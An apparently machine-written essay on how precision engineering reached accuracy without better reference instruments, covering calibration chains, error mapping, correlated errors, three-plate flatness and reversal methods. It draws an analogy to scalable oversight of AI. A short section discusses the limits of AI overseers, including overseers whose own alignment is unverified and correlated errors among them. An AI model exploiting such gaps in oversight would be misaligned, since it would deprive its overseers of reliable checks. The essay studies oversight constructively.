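# How precision engineering reached accuracy beyond its starting instruments, and whether scalable oversight can do the same

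## Accuracy, error and the problem of the first standard

Precision engineering is the branch of engineering that makes and measures objects with very small errors, such as plates flat to a fraction of a micrometre, screws with even threads and circles divided into equal angles. It depends on metrology, the science of measurement. An engineer normally finds out how far to trust an instrument by comparing it with a better one, which was itself compared with one better still. But the makers of the first good straightedges and screws had nothing as good to check them against, and they had to use tools less accurate than the results. Researchers in AI safety now face the similar question of how people can check the work of AI systems more capable than they are.

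### The errors of one ruler

A machinist measures a bar exactly 200 mm long with a steel ruler that has half a millimetre worn off its zero end. The ruler is marked in millimetres. The machinist sets the bar and the ruler against the same stop, reads the far end four times, estimating tenths by eye, and gets 200.4, 200.6, 200.5 and 200.5 mm. The readings agree to within 0.2 mm, but all of them are about 0.5 mm too high because the ruler is worn.

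Accuracy is the closeness of a measurement, or of a made object, to the true value or ideal shape, and the ruler is off by about 0.5 mm. Repeatability is the closeness of repeated readings to one another, whether or not they are correct, and the ruler's readings agree well. Resolution is the smallest difference an instrument can show. The ruler's is about 0.1 mm, and a finer scale would not correct the error from its worn end. Slocum (2000), in *Understanding and modeling errors in machines*, summarises the three for engineering students as telling the truth, telling the same story each time, and the detail of the story.

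The half millimetre is a systematic error and the scatter around it is random error. The *International vocabulary of metrology* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2012), the field's standard dictionary, defines a systematic error as one that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement. The worn end causes a constant error. If the maker had instead spaced every mark 0.1 per cent too wide, the error would vary predictably with length, and a 200 mm bar would read 0.2 mm short and a 300 mm bar 0.3 mm short. Random error varies unpredictably from reading to reading.

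Repeating a measurement with the same ruler, used the same way, reveals only the scatter in the readings. Systematic error is how far the readings are, on average, from the true value, which the machinist does not know. Machinists usually use a reading from a better instrument in its place.

### The calibration chain

Calibration means finding an instrument's errors by comparing it with a reference, normally a more accurate one. *Evaluating the Effect of Accuracy Ratios on the Percent of Calibrations* (Navard, 1990) described the hierarchy of standards at the laboratory at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The top level was either national standards, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains, or intrinsic standards, which are based on natural phenomena such as the speed of light or the triple point of water. The laboratory's reference standards took their values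 from these. The laboratory used its reference standards only to calibrate transfer standards, because handling could make the reference standards less accurate. It used the transfer standards to calibrate working standards, which technicians then used to calibrate customers' instruments.

Each comparison in the chain treats the upper instrument's reading as true, so any error in that reading passes to the lower instrument, whose own scatter adds to it. The JCGM notes that uncertainty "necessarily increases" along such a sequence, so accuracy does not grow at any step.

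Laboratories try to keep inherited error small by using a reference several times more accurate than the instrument it checks. An instrument with tolerance T, checked at a ratio of R:1, needs a reference with tolerance T/R. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total exceeds the instrument's error alone by about 0.5 per cent with a 10:1 reference, 3 per cent with a 4:1 reference and 41 per cent with a 1:1 reference. Systematic errors in the same direction add directly, so the increases become 10, 25 and 100 per cent.

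The accepted ratio was 10:1 until about 1970. By then instruments had improved so much that laboratories could no longer find references ten times better. By Navard's account, the calibration community "arbitrarily" lowered the ratio to 4:1 by tacit agreement, without knowing what effect this would have. According to Song (1997), in *The Guidelines for Expressing Measurement Uncertainties and the 4:1 Test Uncertainty Ratio*, the US military standard MIL-STD-45662A adopted 4:1 in 1988 and a national standard, ANSI/NCSL Z540-1, incorporated it in 1994. Song also points out that the ratio depends on how uncertainties are calculated. After NIST began to change its method in 1992, the calculated uncertainties in many cases fell by half or more, so the ratios rose even though the instruments had not improved.

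Navard simulated chains of up to five successive calibrations, with 10,000 runs for each set of conditions, and counted how often good instruments were rejected and bad ones passed. At accuracy ratios of 4:1 and above, both error rates stayed fairly level down the chain. At 1:1, which was already the best that some disciplines could manage, both rose with each calibration. References that were out of tolerance caused more mistakes, and the number grew the further out they were. These results depend on an assumption about the size of the systematic errors, which Navard had to make by intuition because the laboratory's metrologists could offer no practical guidance.

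The ratios compound up the chain. A workshop gauge good to 10 micrometres, three links below the top, needs a top standard good to 0.16 micrometres at 4:1, or to 10 nanometres at 10:1. For some quantities, a different method of measurement supplies the top link. JCGM gives the example of a pipette, whose volume can be found without any standard of volume by weighing the water it delivers and correcting for the water's density at that temperature. This shifts part of the accuracy requirement to the balance. Flatness, straightness and the equal division of a circle are harder to get this way. They are ideal shapes defined by geometry, and no institute can keep a perfect plane for others to copy.

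### Checking without a better reference

Evans, Hocken and Estler (1996), in *Self-Calibration*, surveyed the techniques that engineers have developed for measuring parts accurately without an externally calibrated object. Self-calibration finds the errors of an instrument or object by comparing imperfect things in several arrangements. (JCGM warn that people often misapply the word to the mere adjustment of an instrument.)

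The bar measured 200.5 mm from the end of the worn ruler. If it starts at the 10 mm mark instead, it reaches 210.0 mm, which gives a length of 200.0 mm. The disagreement reveals the worn end without a better ruler. But if the end is sound and the marks are 0.1 per cent too far apart, the bar measures 199.8 mm from the end and from every mark. These results agree with each other but are all wrong. The wide spacing is therefore an undetectable error for this procedure, meaning that no comparison in the procedure can reveal it.

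Making an accurate object is also a separate task from certifying that it is accurate. JCGM defines verification as providing objective evidence that an item meets specified requirements. A craftsman might scrape a plate to within a micrometre of flat by luck, but without such evidence nobody would have grounds to choose it over another plate. The opposite case, an inaccurate object whose error is known, is common and useful. If a laboratory measures a steel block sold as 25 mm long and certifies its length as 25.003 mm, anyone who reads the certificate can allow for the error. Some procedures both produce accuracy and verify it. When a machinist works three plates against one another in pairs, the marks that show where to scrape also show when the plates are flat.

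### Correcting a machine that repeats

In the 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS, now NIST) applied the logic of the certificate to a whole machine, as Ted Doiron recounts in *Three Dimensional Metrology*, a NIST history. A coordinate measuring machine moves a probe and a part relative to each other along three perpendicular axes and records the positions of points on the part. Each axis has six errors: the slide can travel the wrong distance, stray in either of two sideways directions, or rotate slightly about any of three lines. The three axes therefore have eighteen errors between them, and three more arise when the axes are not exactly at right angles to each other. Builders had traditionally reduced all these errors by making the slideways as nearly perfect as possible, which was slow and expensive.

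The NBS group started from the observation that errors which repeat can be corrected mathematically. A crude machine had the most room for improvement, but most crude machines also had large random errors, which a correction table cannot remove. The group therefore chose an already extremely accurate machine, an M5Z from the Moore Special Tool Company. Its motion repeated to about 25 nanometres in two axes and somewhat less closely in the third. The machine repeated better than its scale, a lead screw that was among the most accurate in the world, so the group fitted laser interferometers, which measure distance in wavelengths of light, and kept the screw only to drive the motion.

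Next they mapped the errors. Using external interferometers, straightedges and electronic levels, they measured how the machine's motion departed from the ideal at points 5 cm apart in all three directions, throughout the working volume. The lattice was so dense because nobody knew how much the structure would bend as it moved. A computer could then use the stored errors to correct each reading. If the machine reports

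m = x + E(x) + e,

where x is the true position, E(x) the repeatable error there and e the random error, then subtracting the mapped value Ê(x) leaves

m − Ê(x) = x + [E(x) − Ê(x)] + e.

After correction, the error of the map and the random error remain. The 25 nanometres therefore limited how much the correction could improve a single reading, and the map could be no more accurate than the interferometers and straightedges used to make it. Error mapping allows the machine itself to be less accurate, but it does not explain how a straightedge is made straight in the first place.

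Error mapping was a great success as a way of building machines. An accurate machine had previously needed both high repeatability and small error motions, but now it needed only high repeatability. Doiron credits this change with much of the rapid improvement in measuring machines during the 1980s, and reports that virtually all of them are now error-mapped.

Machine-tool builders had reached a similar view from practice. *Principles and Techniques for Designing Precision Machines* (Hale, 1999) quotes Robert Donaldson of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, who wrote in 1972 that a machine can be repeatable without being accurate and that such a machine is far easier to correct. In a later Livermore project on a production machine tool, engineers realigned the axes, controlled the temperature and then applied an error map. Together these steps cut the errors across the working volume nearly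 tenfold. Realignment removed most of the geometric error, so the map accounts for only part of the improvement.

Hale also reports a stronger doctrine, defended by Donaldson's colleague James Bryan, that machine errors have causes and that the amount of "random" error depends mainly on the user's time, money and skill. A drift that follows the room temperature looks random to someone who has no thermometer. Once an engineer has found the connection, they can treat the drift as a systematic error and try to correct it. Whether an error counts as random therefore depends partly on the machine and partly on what its users have found out about it.

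### What averaging can remove

When no one can find the cause of an error, averaging repeated readings can still reduce it. Suppose n readings have independent random errors, each with standard deviation s, the usual measure of spread. Some errors are high and others low, so they partly cancel, and the error of the mean has standard deviation s/√n. Averaging sixteen readings therefore cuts the standard deviation to a quarter, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

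Independence carries the whole argument. Imagine sixteen people who each measure the bar with a different ruler, all sixteen rulers having come from one factory that copied its marks from one slightly faulty master. Each person's error now has a part that all share and a part of its own. Let r be the correlation between any two of the errors, which in this picture is the fraction of the variance s² that comes from the shared part. The variance of the sum of n errors contains n terms of size s² and n(n − 1) cross terms of size rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

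s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

The second term shrinks as n grows but the first stays the same, so the error of the mean can never fall below s√r, however many people take part.

| Number of readings | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s | 1.00s | 1.00s |
| 4 | 0.50s | 0.54s | 0.66s |
| 16 | 0.25s | 0.33s | 0.54s |
| 100 | 0.10s | 0.24s | 0.51s |
| No limit | 0 | 0.22s | 0.50s |

With r = 0.25, sixteen readings are equivalent to between three and four independent ones, and adding more readings can never raise that above four. A correlation of 0.05, which would be easy to overlook, more than doubles the error in the average of a hundred readings.

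The scatter of the readings does not reveal this, because the shared part moves all sixteen results together and so adds nothing to the differences between them. At r = 0.25 the visible spread is about 0.87s. Someone who divided that spread by √16 would report an uncertainty of about 0.22s, when the real figure is 0.54s. JCGM therefore requires anyone who combines uncertainties to account for the correlations between them, but a laboratory needs information from outside the readings to know or estimate r.

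### The first standard in AI oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people or weaker AI systems supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions: Amodei and colleagues in 2016 wrote of using limited amounts of human oversight effectively in training, and Bowman and colleagues in 2022 of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The second definition raises the problem of the first standard. An ordinary calibration chain would require an overseer several times more reliable than the system under test, and when the system outperforms every available person, no available person can fill that role. If another AI does the overseeing, it needs checking too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*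 (2026) names as a core research gap that the alignment of the overseer AIs, meaning whether they pursue the aims people intend for them, "is itself unverified". Averaging the verdicts of several overseers helps only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Engineers solved their version of the problem by comparing imperfect objects in ways that exposed the errors, and an overseer weaker than the system it checks needs comparisons that expose wrong answers in the same way.

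## Three plates that make each other flat

A surface plate is a thick slab of cast iron or granite with one very flat face. Machinists stand their work on it to measure heights, and they rub other surfaces against it to check whether they are flat. London toolmakers in the 1820s had no flatter surface to copy, so they took three roughly flat plates and fitted them to one another in pairs until every pair matched.

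The lack of flat surfaces mattered because machine tools passed their own faults on to the parts they made. A planing machine moves the metal and the cutter past each other on slides, so a bend in the slides reappears in the finished part. If that part is a slide for a new machine, the new machine has the same bend. Joseph Whitworth (1803–1887), a Manchester toolmaker, made this argument to the British Association for the Advancement of Science at Glasgow in 1840. He told the meeting that steam-engine valves, printing tables and slides of all kinds needed true surfaces, and that few mechanics had any distinct idea of how to get one.

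### Maudslay, Whitworth and the disputed credit

Whitworth had learned the trade in London, where he joined Henry Maudslay's engineering works in 1825. Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth* reprints his own account of his work there. The best plates of the time came from planing the metal and then grinding it, and "they were never true". He gave up grinding for scraping and worked two plates together until they matched. He then saw that a hollow plate and a domed one would match as well as two flat ones, so he made a third and adjusted all three until they agreed. According to an 1888 obituary, Whitworth suggested to the man at the next bench, a Yorkshireman named John Hampson, that one true plate ought to lift another, and Hampson replied, "Tha knows nowt about it." Whitworth carried on at his lodgings and eventually invited Hampson round to see the finished plates.

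James Nasmyth, who became Maudslay's assistant in 1829, gave a different account in his 1883 autobiography. He wrote that Maudslay kept standard planes on the benches so his workmen could check their work against them. The shop made the planes three at a time, rubbing each against the others and removing the last high points with hard steel scrapers. Nasmyth believed the technique was "a very old mechanical 'dodge'". Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay* reproduces the passage from Joseph Roe's *English and American Tool Builders* (1916). Roe accepted Nasmyth's account and treated Whitworth's work as a refinement of Maudslay's.

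Nasmyth's testimony has weaknesses, which two essays in *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age* (Cantrell and Cookson, 2002) discuss. John Cantrell notes that the claim is missing from both the summary of Maudslay's achievements by his partner Joshua Field and an earlier biographical chapter by Samuel Smiles. Angus Buchanan points out that Whitworth had left by the time Nasmyth arrived, so Nasmyth may have seen a routine that Whitworth had improved. The two men were also rivals who avoided mentioning each other for most of their lives. But Whitworth was a junior craftsman in Maudslay's shop, working on a problem that the whole shop knew about, and Cantrell thinks it quite likely that Maudslay set it for him. A generally admiring obituary of Whitworth in *Engineering* in 1887 said outright that others had proposed the true plane before him.

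The idea of matching plates in threes is therefore probably older than Whitworth, although the evidence that Maudslay used it comes largely from one man's memory half a century later. Whitworth has a better claim to making scraping the main finishing process, and nobody disputes that he publicised the method. CircuitousRoot, a website on historical workshop practice, traces three differing versions of his 1840 paper: a third party's report for the British Association, a text in the *Mechanics' Magazine* of January 1841 that may be a listener's transcription, and the one Whitworth later reprinted himself. Some later writers wrongly place the paper at another Glasgow meeting, in 1856, where Whitworth only referred back to it.

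### Colour, scraper and grinding

The machinist first planes or files the plates as flat as ordinary tools allow, then spreads a thin film of colour over one of them. Whitworth recommended red ochre in oil, and modern fitters mostly use Prussian blue. The machinist lays the second plate face down on the coloured one, rubs it about and lifts it off. If both plates were flat, the colour would cover the second one evenly, but in practice it appears in spots that mark where the plate stood high enough to touch. The machinist shaves a little metal off each spot with a hand scraper, wipes both plates, renews the colour and tries again. As the work goes on, the spots multiply and spread over the whole face.

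Grinding lacks this control. Holtzapffel explained in *Turning And Mechanical Manipulation*, a workshop manual of the 1840s, that the accuracy of a ground shape generally depends on the grinder being an exact counterpart of it. Grinding a flat surface therefore requires a flat grinder, which leaves the problem of making the first standard unsolved. Rubbing two plates together with abrasive between them does not solve it either. According to Chest of Books' *Finishing Of Surface Plates*, grinding generally leaves the upper plate convex and the lower one concave, because the lower plate carries the weight of the upper. The plates thus tend towards curves that fit each other, a fault that comparing the two cannot reveal.

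Whitworth objected to grinding as a way of correcting plates, but his objection does not apply to the logic of using three. In *The Whitworth Three Plates Method*, Weinhoffer (2017) describes a version in which the maker laps the plates, rubbing them together with fine abrasive and changing the pairs in rotation. Machinists cannot scrape granite like iron, so they finish granite plates by lapping. On cast iron, scraping has the advantage of removing metal only where the colour has shown a high spot.

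### Why two plates fail and three succeed

Let a, b and c be the heights, in micrometres, of the centres of plates A, B and C above their edges, with domes positive and hollows negative. When the machinist lays B face down on A, the fit at the centre depends only on the sum a + b. If the sum is 4, the plates touch in the middle and leave a gap of 4 micrometres round the edge when the upper plate is level. If the sum is −4, they touch round the edge and leave the same gap in the middle.

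A perfect fit between two plates means a + b = 0. Two flat plates satisfy this, but so does a dome paired with a hollow of equal depth, such as 6 and −6. Scraping the same pair further cannot help, because the machinist has one equation and two unknowns. Well-fitted plates float on the film of air between them and then cling so tightly that they part only by sliding, but this doesn't show that they are flat. Whitworth realised after his remark to Hampson that a dome and a matching hollow would do the same.

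With a third plate there are three pairs and three equations. Suppose the machinist measures the gaps and finds

a + b = 4,
b + c = −2,
c + a = 6.

Each height appears in two of the equations, so adding all three gives 2(a + b + c) = 8, and a + b + c = 4. Subtracting each pair's sum from 4 gives the height of the third plate, so a = 4 − (−2) = 6, b = 4 − 6 = −2 and c = 4 − 4 = 0. Plate A is domed by 6 micrometres, B is hollow by 2 and C is level at its centre, although the machinist has never compared any of them with a flat surface. If all three pairs fit, the three sums are zero, and so are a, b and c.

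All three comparisons are necessary. If B fits A and C fits A, then b = −a and c = −a, so B and C have the same shape but are not necessarily flat. CircuitousRoot complains about people who repeat the rule that two plates equal to a third must be flat, and refers them to *The Foundations of Mechanical Accuracy* (1970) by Wayne Moore, whose company built the measuring machine that NBS later error-mapped.

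Holtzapffel describes in a footnote how joiners made straightedges using two pieces of wood. They planed both until the working edges met without a gap, which meant their errors cancelled (a + b = 0). Then they laid the pieces side by side with both edges facing up, lined up the ends, and ran their fingers across the joint. If they felt no step anywhere along it, the errors were also equal (a − b = 0), so both edges had to be straight. The second comparison works because it gives B's error the opposite sign. It can't be used for broad plates, because two plates side by side meet only along one border.

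### Working the pairs in rotation

A machinist with a scraper usually works from the colour that shows where two plates touch, rather than from measured gaps that could go into equations. The skill is in deciding which plate to cut, and Holtzapffel set out three routines for doing so. In each, the machinist works two of the plates into "counterparts" and uses the third as the "arbiter". The counterparts are A and B in the first routine, A and C in the second, and B and C in the third, after which the cycle repeats. Throughout, the machinist picks two plates that show the same kind of error and alters them by equal amounts.

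The plates above start with a = 6, b = −2 and c = 0. Since a and b sum to 4, A and B touch in the middle. The machinist takes 2 micrometres off the centre of each, leaving a = 4 and b = −4, and they now fit. The machinist next scrapes C until it fits A, which makes c = −4. B and C then touch only round the edges, with a gap of 8 micrometres in the middle. Benjamin, in *Wrinkles And Recipes, Compiled From The Scientific American*, gives this edge contact as the sign that A and B were not flat even though they fitted. The machinist lowers the edges of B and C by 4 micrometres each, which makes both flat, and then scrapes A to fit B.

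In theory the plates are flat after one round, but in practice nobody divides a correction exactly in half. If B takes 60 per cent of the 8 micrometres and C takes 40, they finish at 0.8 and −0.8. They fit each other perfectly, but neither is flat. Fitting A to B then gives a = −0.8, so A and C now share the same error, and another 60:40 split reduces it to 0.16. The error falls to a fifth each time. If the machinist made the whole correction to B, it would change from −4 to 4 while C stayed at −4, and the round would achieve nothing, which is why Holtzapffel insisted on altering both plates equally.

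He expected wooden straightedges to need three or four repetitions. Plates took much longer because of their area, and because anyone who cut too deep at one point had to lower the rest of the surface to match. He warned that the plates could get worse late in the work without the operator noticing.

### Four plates in a ring

More plates do not always mean better evidence. Suppose a workshop makes four and compares A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A. Four perfect fits give

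a + b = 0, b + c = 0, c + d = 0, d + a = 0.

The first three equations make b = −a, c = a and d = −a. The comparison of D with A is then zero whatever the value of a, so it adds no information. Two plates domed by 6 micrometres and two hollowed by 6 will pass every test if they alternate round the ring. Chest of Books describes the same result in grinding, where four similar plates that start equally flat end up as two convex and two concave, with the concave ones as far from flat as the convex ones.

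Comparing A with C, across the ring, exposes the fault, because both are domes and touch in the middle. Perfect fits prove the centres level only if some chain of comparisons returns to its starting plate after an odd number of steps. Each fit reverses the sign of the error, so if the starting plate's error is a, an odd number of reversals gives a = −a, which is true only when a is zero. A ring of five would therefore work, as would four plates with one diagonal comparison. Three is the smallest number that works, and so the cheapest, but *The testing of plane surfaces*, a Royal Society paper of 1912, asserted that making plates in triplicate is the only way to originate a true plane.

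### The errors that survive three fits

So far the algebra covers only the centre of each plate. The same equations hold along the whole length of a straightedge, because the maker can roll one straightedge over about its long axis so that each point meets the point at the same distance along the other. Three fits then make every point level. A plate also has width, so turning it over swaps left and right.

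Mark each face with coordinates x, to the right of the centre, and y, up from the centre, and let a(x, y) be the height of plate A at that point above the plate's own average plane. When the machinist turns B over on to A like the page of a book, the point x on A meets the point −x on B. A perfect fit therefore means

a(x, y) + b(−x, y) = 0,

and the other two pairs give

b(x, y) + c(−x, y) = 0,
c(x, y) + a(−x, y) = 0.

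From the fit of A with B, b(x, y) = −a(−x, y). Putting this into the fit of B with C gives c(x, y) = a(x, y), and the fit of C with A then requires

a(x, y) = −a(−x, y).

So A can have any shape in which the right half mirrors the left with its heights reversed, known as a shape that is odd in x. B and C must have the same shape as A. The three fits remove every dome and hollow, but they leave a family of other errors that repeating the same comparisons cannot reveal.

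The simplest member of the family is the saddle, a(x, y) = kxy, in which two opposite corners are high and the other two are low. Workshops knew it as twist or "cross-winding". Ash, in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, demonstrates it with three square sheets of paper, each marked H for high at the top left and bottom right corners and L for low at the other two. When any two sheets are closed together like a book, every H meets an L, so three twisted plates can pass all three tests. A straightedge can miss the twist too, because the saddle is straight along any line parallel to a side. The error shows along the diagonals, one hollow and the other domed. Holtzapffel told his readers to apply the straightedge obliquely as well as along the length and width, and a maker who did so with a good straightedge would have found the twist.

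Ash's remedy is to repeat the comparisons with one plate of each pair turned through 90 degrees. High corners then meet high corners. If each plate rises by h at its high corners, the two surfaces together stand 2h high there and the plates rock. Ash also looked for a more complicated saddle that could survive the quarter-turn, found none, and worked out a rough proof that none exists. But there is one:

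a(x, y) = kxy(x² − y²).

The shape kxy(x² − y²) is odd in x, so three identical plates of this shape fit in the ordinary position. A quarter-turn replaces x by −y and y by x. That changes the signs of both xy and x² − y², so their product is unchanged and the turned plate fits just as well. In polar coordinates, with r the distance from the centre and θ the angle round it, the shape is (k/4)r⁴ sin 4θ, a wave with four crests and four troughs round the plate. Ash's paper test confirms this. Each side of a square sheet is divided at its middle, and the eight half-sides are marked H and L alternately round the sheet. A quarter-turn moves each mark on by two places, so H replaces H, and closing two sheets like a book still brings every H against an L.

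Turning one plate by a further 45 degrees brings crest against crest and reveals this shape, but a wave with eight crests still passes. Once the plates pass the three ordinary fits, a turned fit also requires the shape to look the same after the turn, so turning through 1/n of a circle always leaves some wave with n crests. A machinist who tries many different angles leaves only waves too fine to matter.

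Sliding also helps. If the plates still fit after a small shift in any direction, with the upper one free to tilt slightly as it settles, the surface must have the same curvature everywhere. That rules out the four-crested wave and everything finer, but not the saddle. Its curvature is uniform, so two twisted plates still fit as they slide over each other. Sliding would also not have exposed the original dome and hollow if both were spherical. The table lists what can remain after three perfect fits when the machinist adds other moves.

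| Extra move | Simplest error that still passes |
|---|---|
| None | saddle, xy |
| Half-turn | saddle, xy |
| Quarter-turn | four-crested wave, xy(x² − y²) |
| Quarter-turn and eighth-turn | eight-crested wave, r⁸ sin 8θ |
| Sliding without turning | saddle, xy |
| Quarter-turn and sliding | none |

If every mismatch could be detected, then, three pairings, one quarter-turn and free sliding would be enough to prove a surface flat. In practice, some moves make errors easier to detect than others. If round plates 300 mm across have a four-crested wave 5 micrometres high at the rim, an eighth-turn produces a mismatch of 10 micrometres, but a 15 mm slide produces at most 2 micrometres, which a thick film of colour might hide.

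The plate's shape also matters. Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* records a pair from Whitworth's Manchester works that measure about 152 by 102 mm. After a quarter-turn, two such plates overlap only in a square at the middle. That square is enough to show a twist, but the turn doesn't directly check the ends, so the maker has to slide the plates to relate the ends to the centre.

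### How flat the plates become

Flatness is now specified as a tolerance, which Modern Machine Shop's *the foundation of dimensional measurement* defines as the distance between two parallel planes that must contain every point on the surface. For a round granite plate 300 mm across, Machinery's Handbook lists tolerances of 1.1 micrometres for the best grade, AA, 2.3 for grade A and 4.6 for grade B. At 1200 mm they rise to 3.3, 6.6 and 13.2. Modern Machine Shop gives about 5 micrometres as the tolerance of a typical workshop plate over its full surface, not counting the effects of dirt, chips and scratches.

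These figures are what the trade now expects of a flat plate, however it was made. They are not measurements of Whitworth's plates. The nineteenth-century evidence is mainly descriptions of even colouring, floating and clinging, which are all signs that two plates fit each other.

The colour film sets one limit on how flat the plates can be shown to be. Colour can pass between the plates wherever the gap is smaller than the film, so an even covering proves only that the gaps are smaller than the film's thickness, t. Each of the three sums could then lie anywhere between −t and t, so the centre of a single plate could be off by as much as 1.5t. A film that hides gaps of 1 micrometre would allow a dome of 1.5 micrometres on one plate against hollows of 0.5 micrometres on the other two. Benjamin's recipe calls for a "hardly perceptible coating". A scraped surface is also not continuous at this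 scale, because the tool leaves shallow hollows between the points of contact. The 1912 Royal Society paper was concerned with how far an instrument's small feet rise and fall as they slide in and out of these hollows.

Sag is more troublesome because it can affect every comparison in the same way. Suppose the lower plate of each pair sinks by 2 micrometres in the middle under the load, while the upper plate keeps its shape. The machinist will stop scraping when a + b = 2, b + c = 2 and c + a = 2. The colour then shows a perfect fit for every pair, even though each plate is domed by 1 micrometre when unloaded. Rotating the pairs exposes errors that belong to one plate, but not an error that the method of comparison adds equally to every pair.

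Plates can sag significantly under their own weight. A solid cast-iron plate 50 mm thick and 300 mm long, resting on its two ends, sags by about 0.3 micrometres. One twice as long and equally thick sags sixteen times as much, about 5 micrometres. A deeper plate bends less, so makers cast deep ribs on the back, which stiffen the plate without the weight of a solid block.

They also changed the feet. Holtzapffel describes plates that stood on four corners and reports Whitworth's proposal to make the ribs converge on three points. Three feet always touch the bench, so the plate bears on the same places wherever it stands. On an uneven bench, a plate with four feet either rocks or bends until all four touch. Lifting one corner this way twists the plate into a saddle, the shape that three ordinary fits cannot detect. The plate that Whitworth showed at Glasgow in 1840 already stood on three bearing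 faces, according to an 1877 book quoted in the Royal Society's *Hexagonal surface plate*.

Heat bends plates too. If the top of a cast-iron plate is warmer than the underside, it expands more and the plate domes. For a plate 300 mm long and 50 mm thick, a difference of one degree Celsius raises the middle by about 2.5 micrometres, more than the whole grade A tolerance. A lamp over the bench or a warm hand on one face could produce part of that difference. If a machinist scrapes the plate flat while it is domed, it will be hollow once it cools.

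Machinery's Handbook warns that surface plates drift out of tolerance and need periodic checks, and Weinhoffer adds that repeated use of one spot wears it down. Calibrators now survey plates with an autocollimator, an optical instrument that measures small changes of slope, or test small, polished flats by the interference of light. Holtzapffel advised putting one of the three finished plates away and using it only to make or correct others, because copying a good standard is far easier than making three from scratch.

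## Turning and shifting the object: reversal, optical flats and measuring stages

Whitworth's method takes three plates, but an engineer can find many errors with a single object by measuring it, turning or sliding it, and measuring it again. The object's errors move with it while the instrument's stay in place, so comparing the measurements can separate the two.

### Levels, squares and straightedges

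Bricklayers check a spirit level by turning it end for end. Let α be the true slope of a wall, in millimetres per metre, and z the level's error. The first reading is α + z. After the turn, the level's error points the other way along the wall, so the second reading is α − z. The average of the readings is the slope, and half their difference is the level's error. If the readings are 0.5 and 0.1, the wall slopes by 0.3 and the level is wrong by 0.2.

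In reversal, engineers repeat a measurement with one part turned round, so that one error changes sign and they can separate it from another. This works only if nothing else changes between the readings. The electronic inclinometers that surveyors use on particle accelerators drift as they warm up (Lestrade, 2011, *Dimensional metrology and positioning operations*). If the operator reverses the instrument promptly, it needs to stay steady to 10 microradians, or 0.01 mm per metre, for about a minute. An inclinometer bolted permanently to a structure cannot be reversed, so it would have to hold its zero indefinitely.

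The same method can test a carpenter's square. The carpenter holds it against the straight edge of a board, draws a line across, then turns the square over and draws another line from the same point. If the square's corner is 90.1 degrees, the two lines lean 0.1 degrees from perpendicular in opposite directions, so the angle between them is 0.2 degrees, twice the error.

Cutting Tool Engineering's *Reversal techniques in measurement* (2014) applies reversal to a machine tool whose two directions of travel should be at right angles. The operator stands a granite square on the table and runs a dial indicator, a gauge with a spring-loaded tip, up its vertical edge. A slope in the readings could come from the machine or from the square. To remove the square's error, the operator turns the square half a turn about that edge, turns the indicator to touch the same edge from the other side, and averages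 the two results. Averaging also removes the tilt caused by a speck of dirt under the square if the dirt sticks to the square and turns with it, but it may not remove the effect of dirt that stays on the table.

The same method measures straightness at every point along a line. An indicator on a machine's slide travels along a straightedge and records the straightedge's error plus the slide's. The engineer then rolls the straightedge over about its long axis, moves the indicator to the other side and repeats the run, which gives the straightedge's error minus the slide's. Hale recommends arranging the test so that the straightedge sags in a direction the indicator does not measure. Sag was harder to avoid with surface plates, because they bent in the same direction as the gaps the machinist was looking for.

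### Donaldson's spindle reversal

A spindle is the rotating shaft that carries the work or the cutting tool, and its axis wanders slightly as it turns. To measure this, an engineer fixes a polished ball to the end of the spindle and sets a displacement sensor beside it. No ball is perfectly round, so the sensor's reading combines the ball's shape errors with the spindle's motion. In 1972, Robert Donaldson described a way to separate the two.

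Let P(θ) be the height of the ball's profile above a perfect circle when the spindle is at angle θ, and S(θ) the spindle's movement towards the sensor. The first run gives

M₁(θ) = P(θ) + S(θ).

The engineer then turns the ball half a turn on the spindle and moves the sensor to the opposite side. At each spindle angle the sensor faces the same point on the ball as before. But a movement of the spindle that used to bring the ball closer now takes it further away, so

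M₂(θ) = P(θ) − S(θ).

Half the sum of the two readings is the ball's error, and half the difference is the spindle's. The table shows this calculation, in nanometres, for an oval ball on a spindle that moves in and out three times per turn.

| Spindle angle | M₁ | M₂ | Ball, (M₁ + M₂)/2 | Spindle, (M₁ − M₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 70 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 60° | −50 | 10 | −20 | −30 |
| 120° | 10 | −50 | −20 | 30 |
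| 180° | 10 | 70 | 40 | −30 |
| 240° | 10 | −50 | −20 | 30 |
| 300° | −50 | 10 | −20 | −30 |

The ball never sits exactly on the spindle's axis, so its surface approaches the sensor and recedes once per turn, by an amount that changes when the engineer remounts it. Engineers remove this effect by subtracting the average and the best-fitting once-per-turn wave from the readings. The subtraction also removes any genuine once-per-turn motion of the spindle towards the sensor.

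The subtraction also leaves a small error of about e²/2r, where e is the distance from the ball's centre to the axis and r is the ball's radius. This error repeats twice per turn, so it looks like a slight ovalness. Cui, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement and analysis of the radial motion error of aerostatic ultra-precision spindle*, cite 4 nanometres for a ball of 12.7 mm radius mounted 10 micrometres off centre. Because the offset is squared, centring the ball to 1 micrometre would reduce the error to 0.04 nanometres.

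Cui and colleagues built a test rig for a spindle that runs on a film of air and looked for other sources of error. The two readings in each pair should come from the same spindle angle, but the sampled angles never matched perfectly. They therefore recorded several revolutions and kept the reading nearest to each intended angle. Using ten revolutions instead of one cut the largest mismatch from 0.298 to 0.05 degrees, and the calculated spindle error fell from 61 to 49 nanometres.

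The motor had a larger effect. With a motor that had 10 pairs of magnetic poles, the readings rose and fell ten times per turn and the error was 175 nanometres, compared with 59 nanometres for a motor with 64 pairs. Reversal can show that this kind of motion comes from the machine rather than the ball, but the result describes the spindle and its motor together, so a different motor requires a new measurement.

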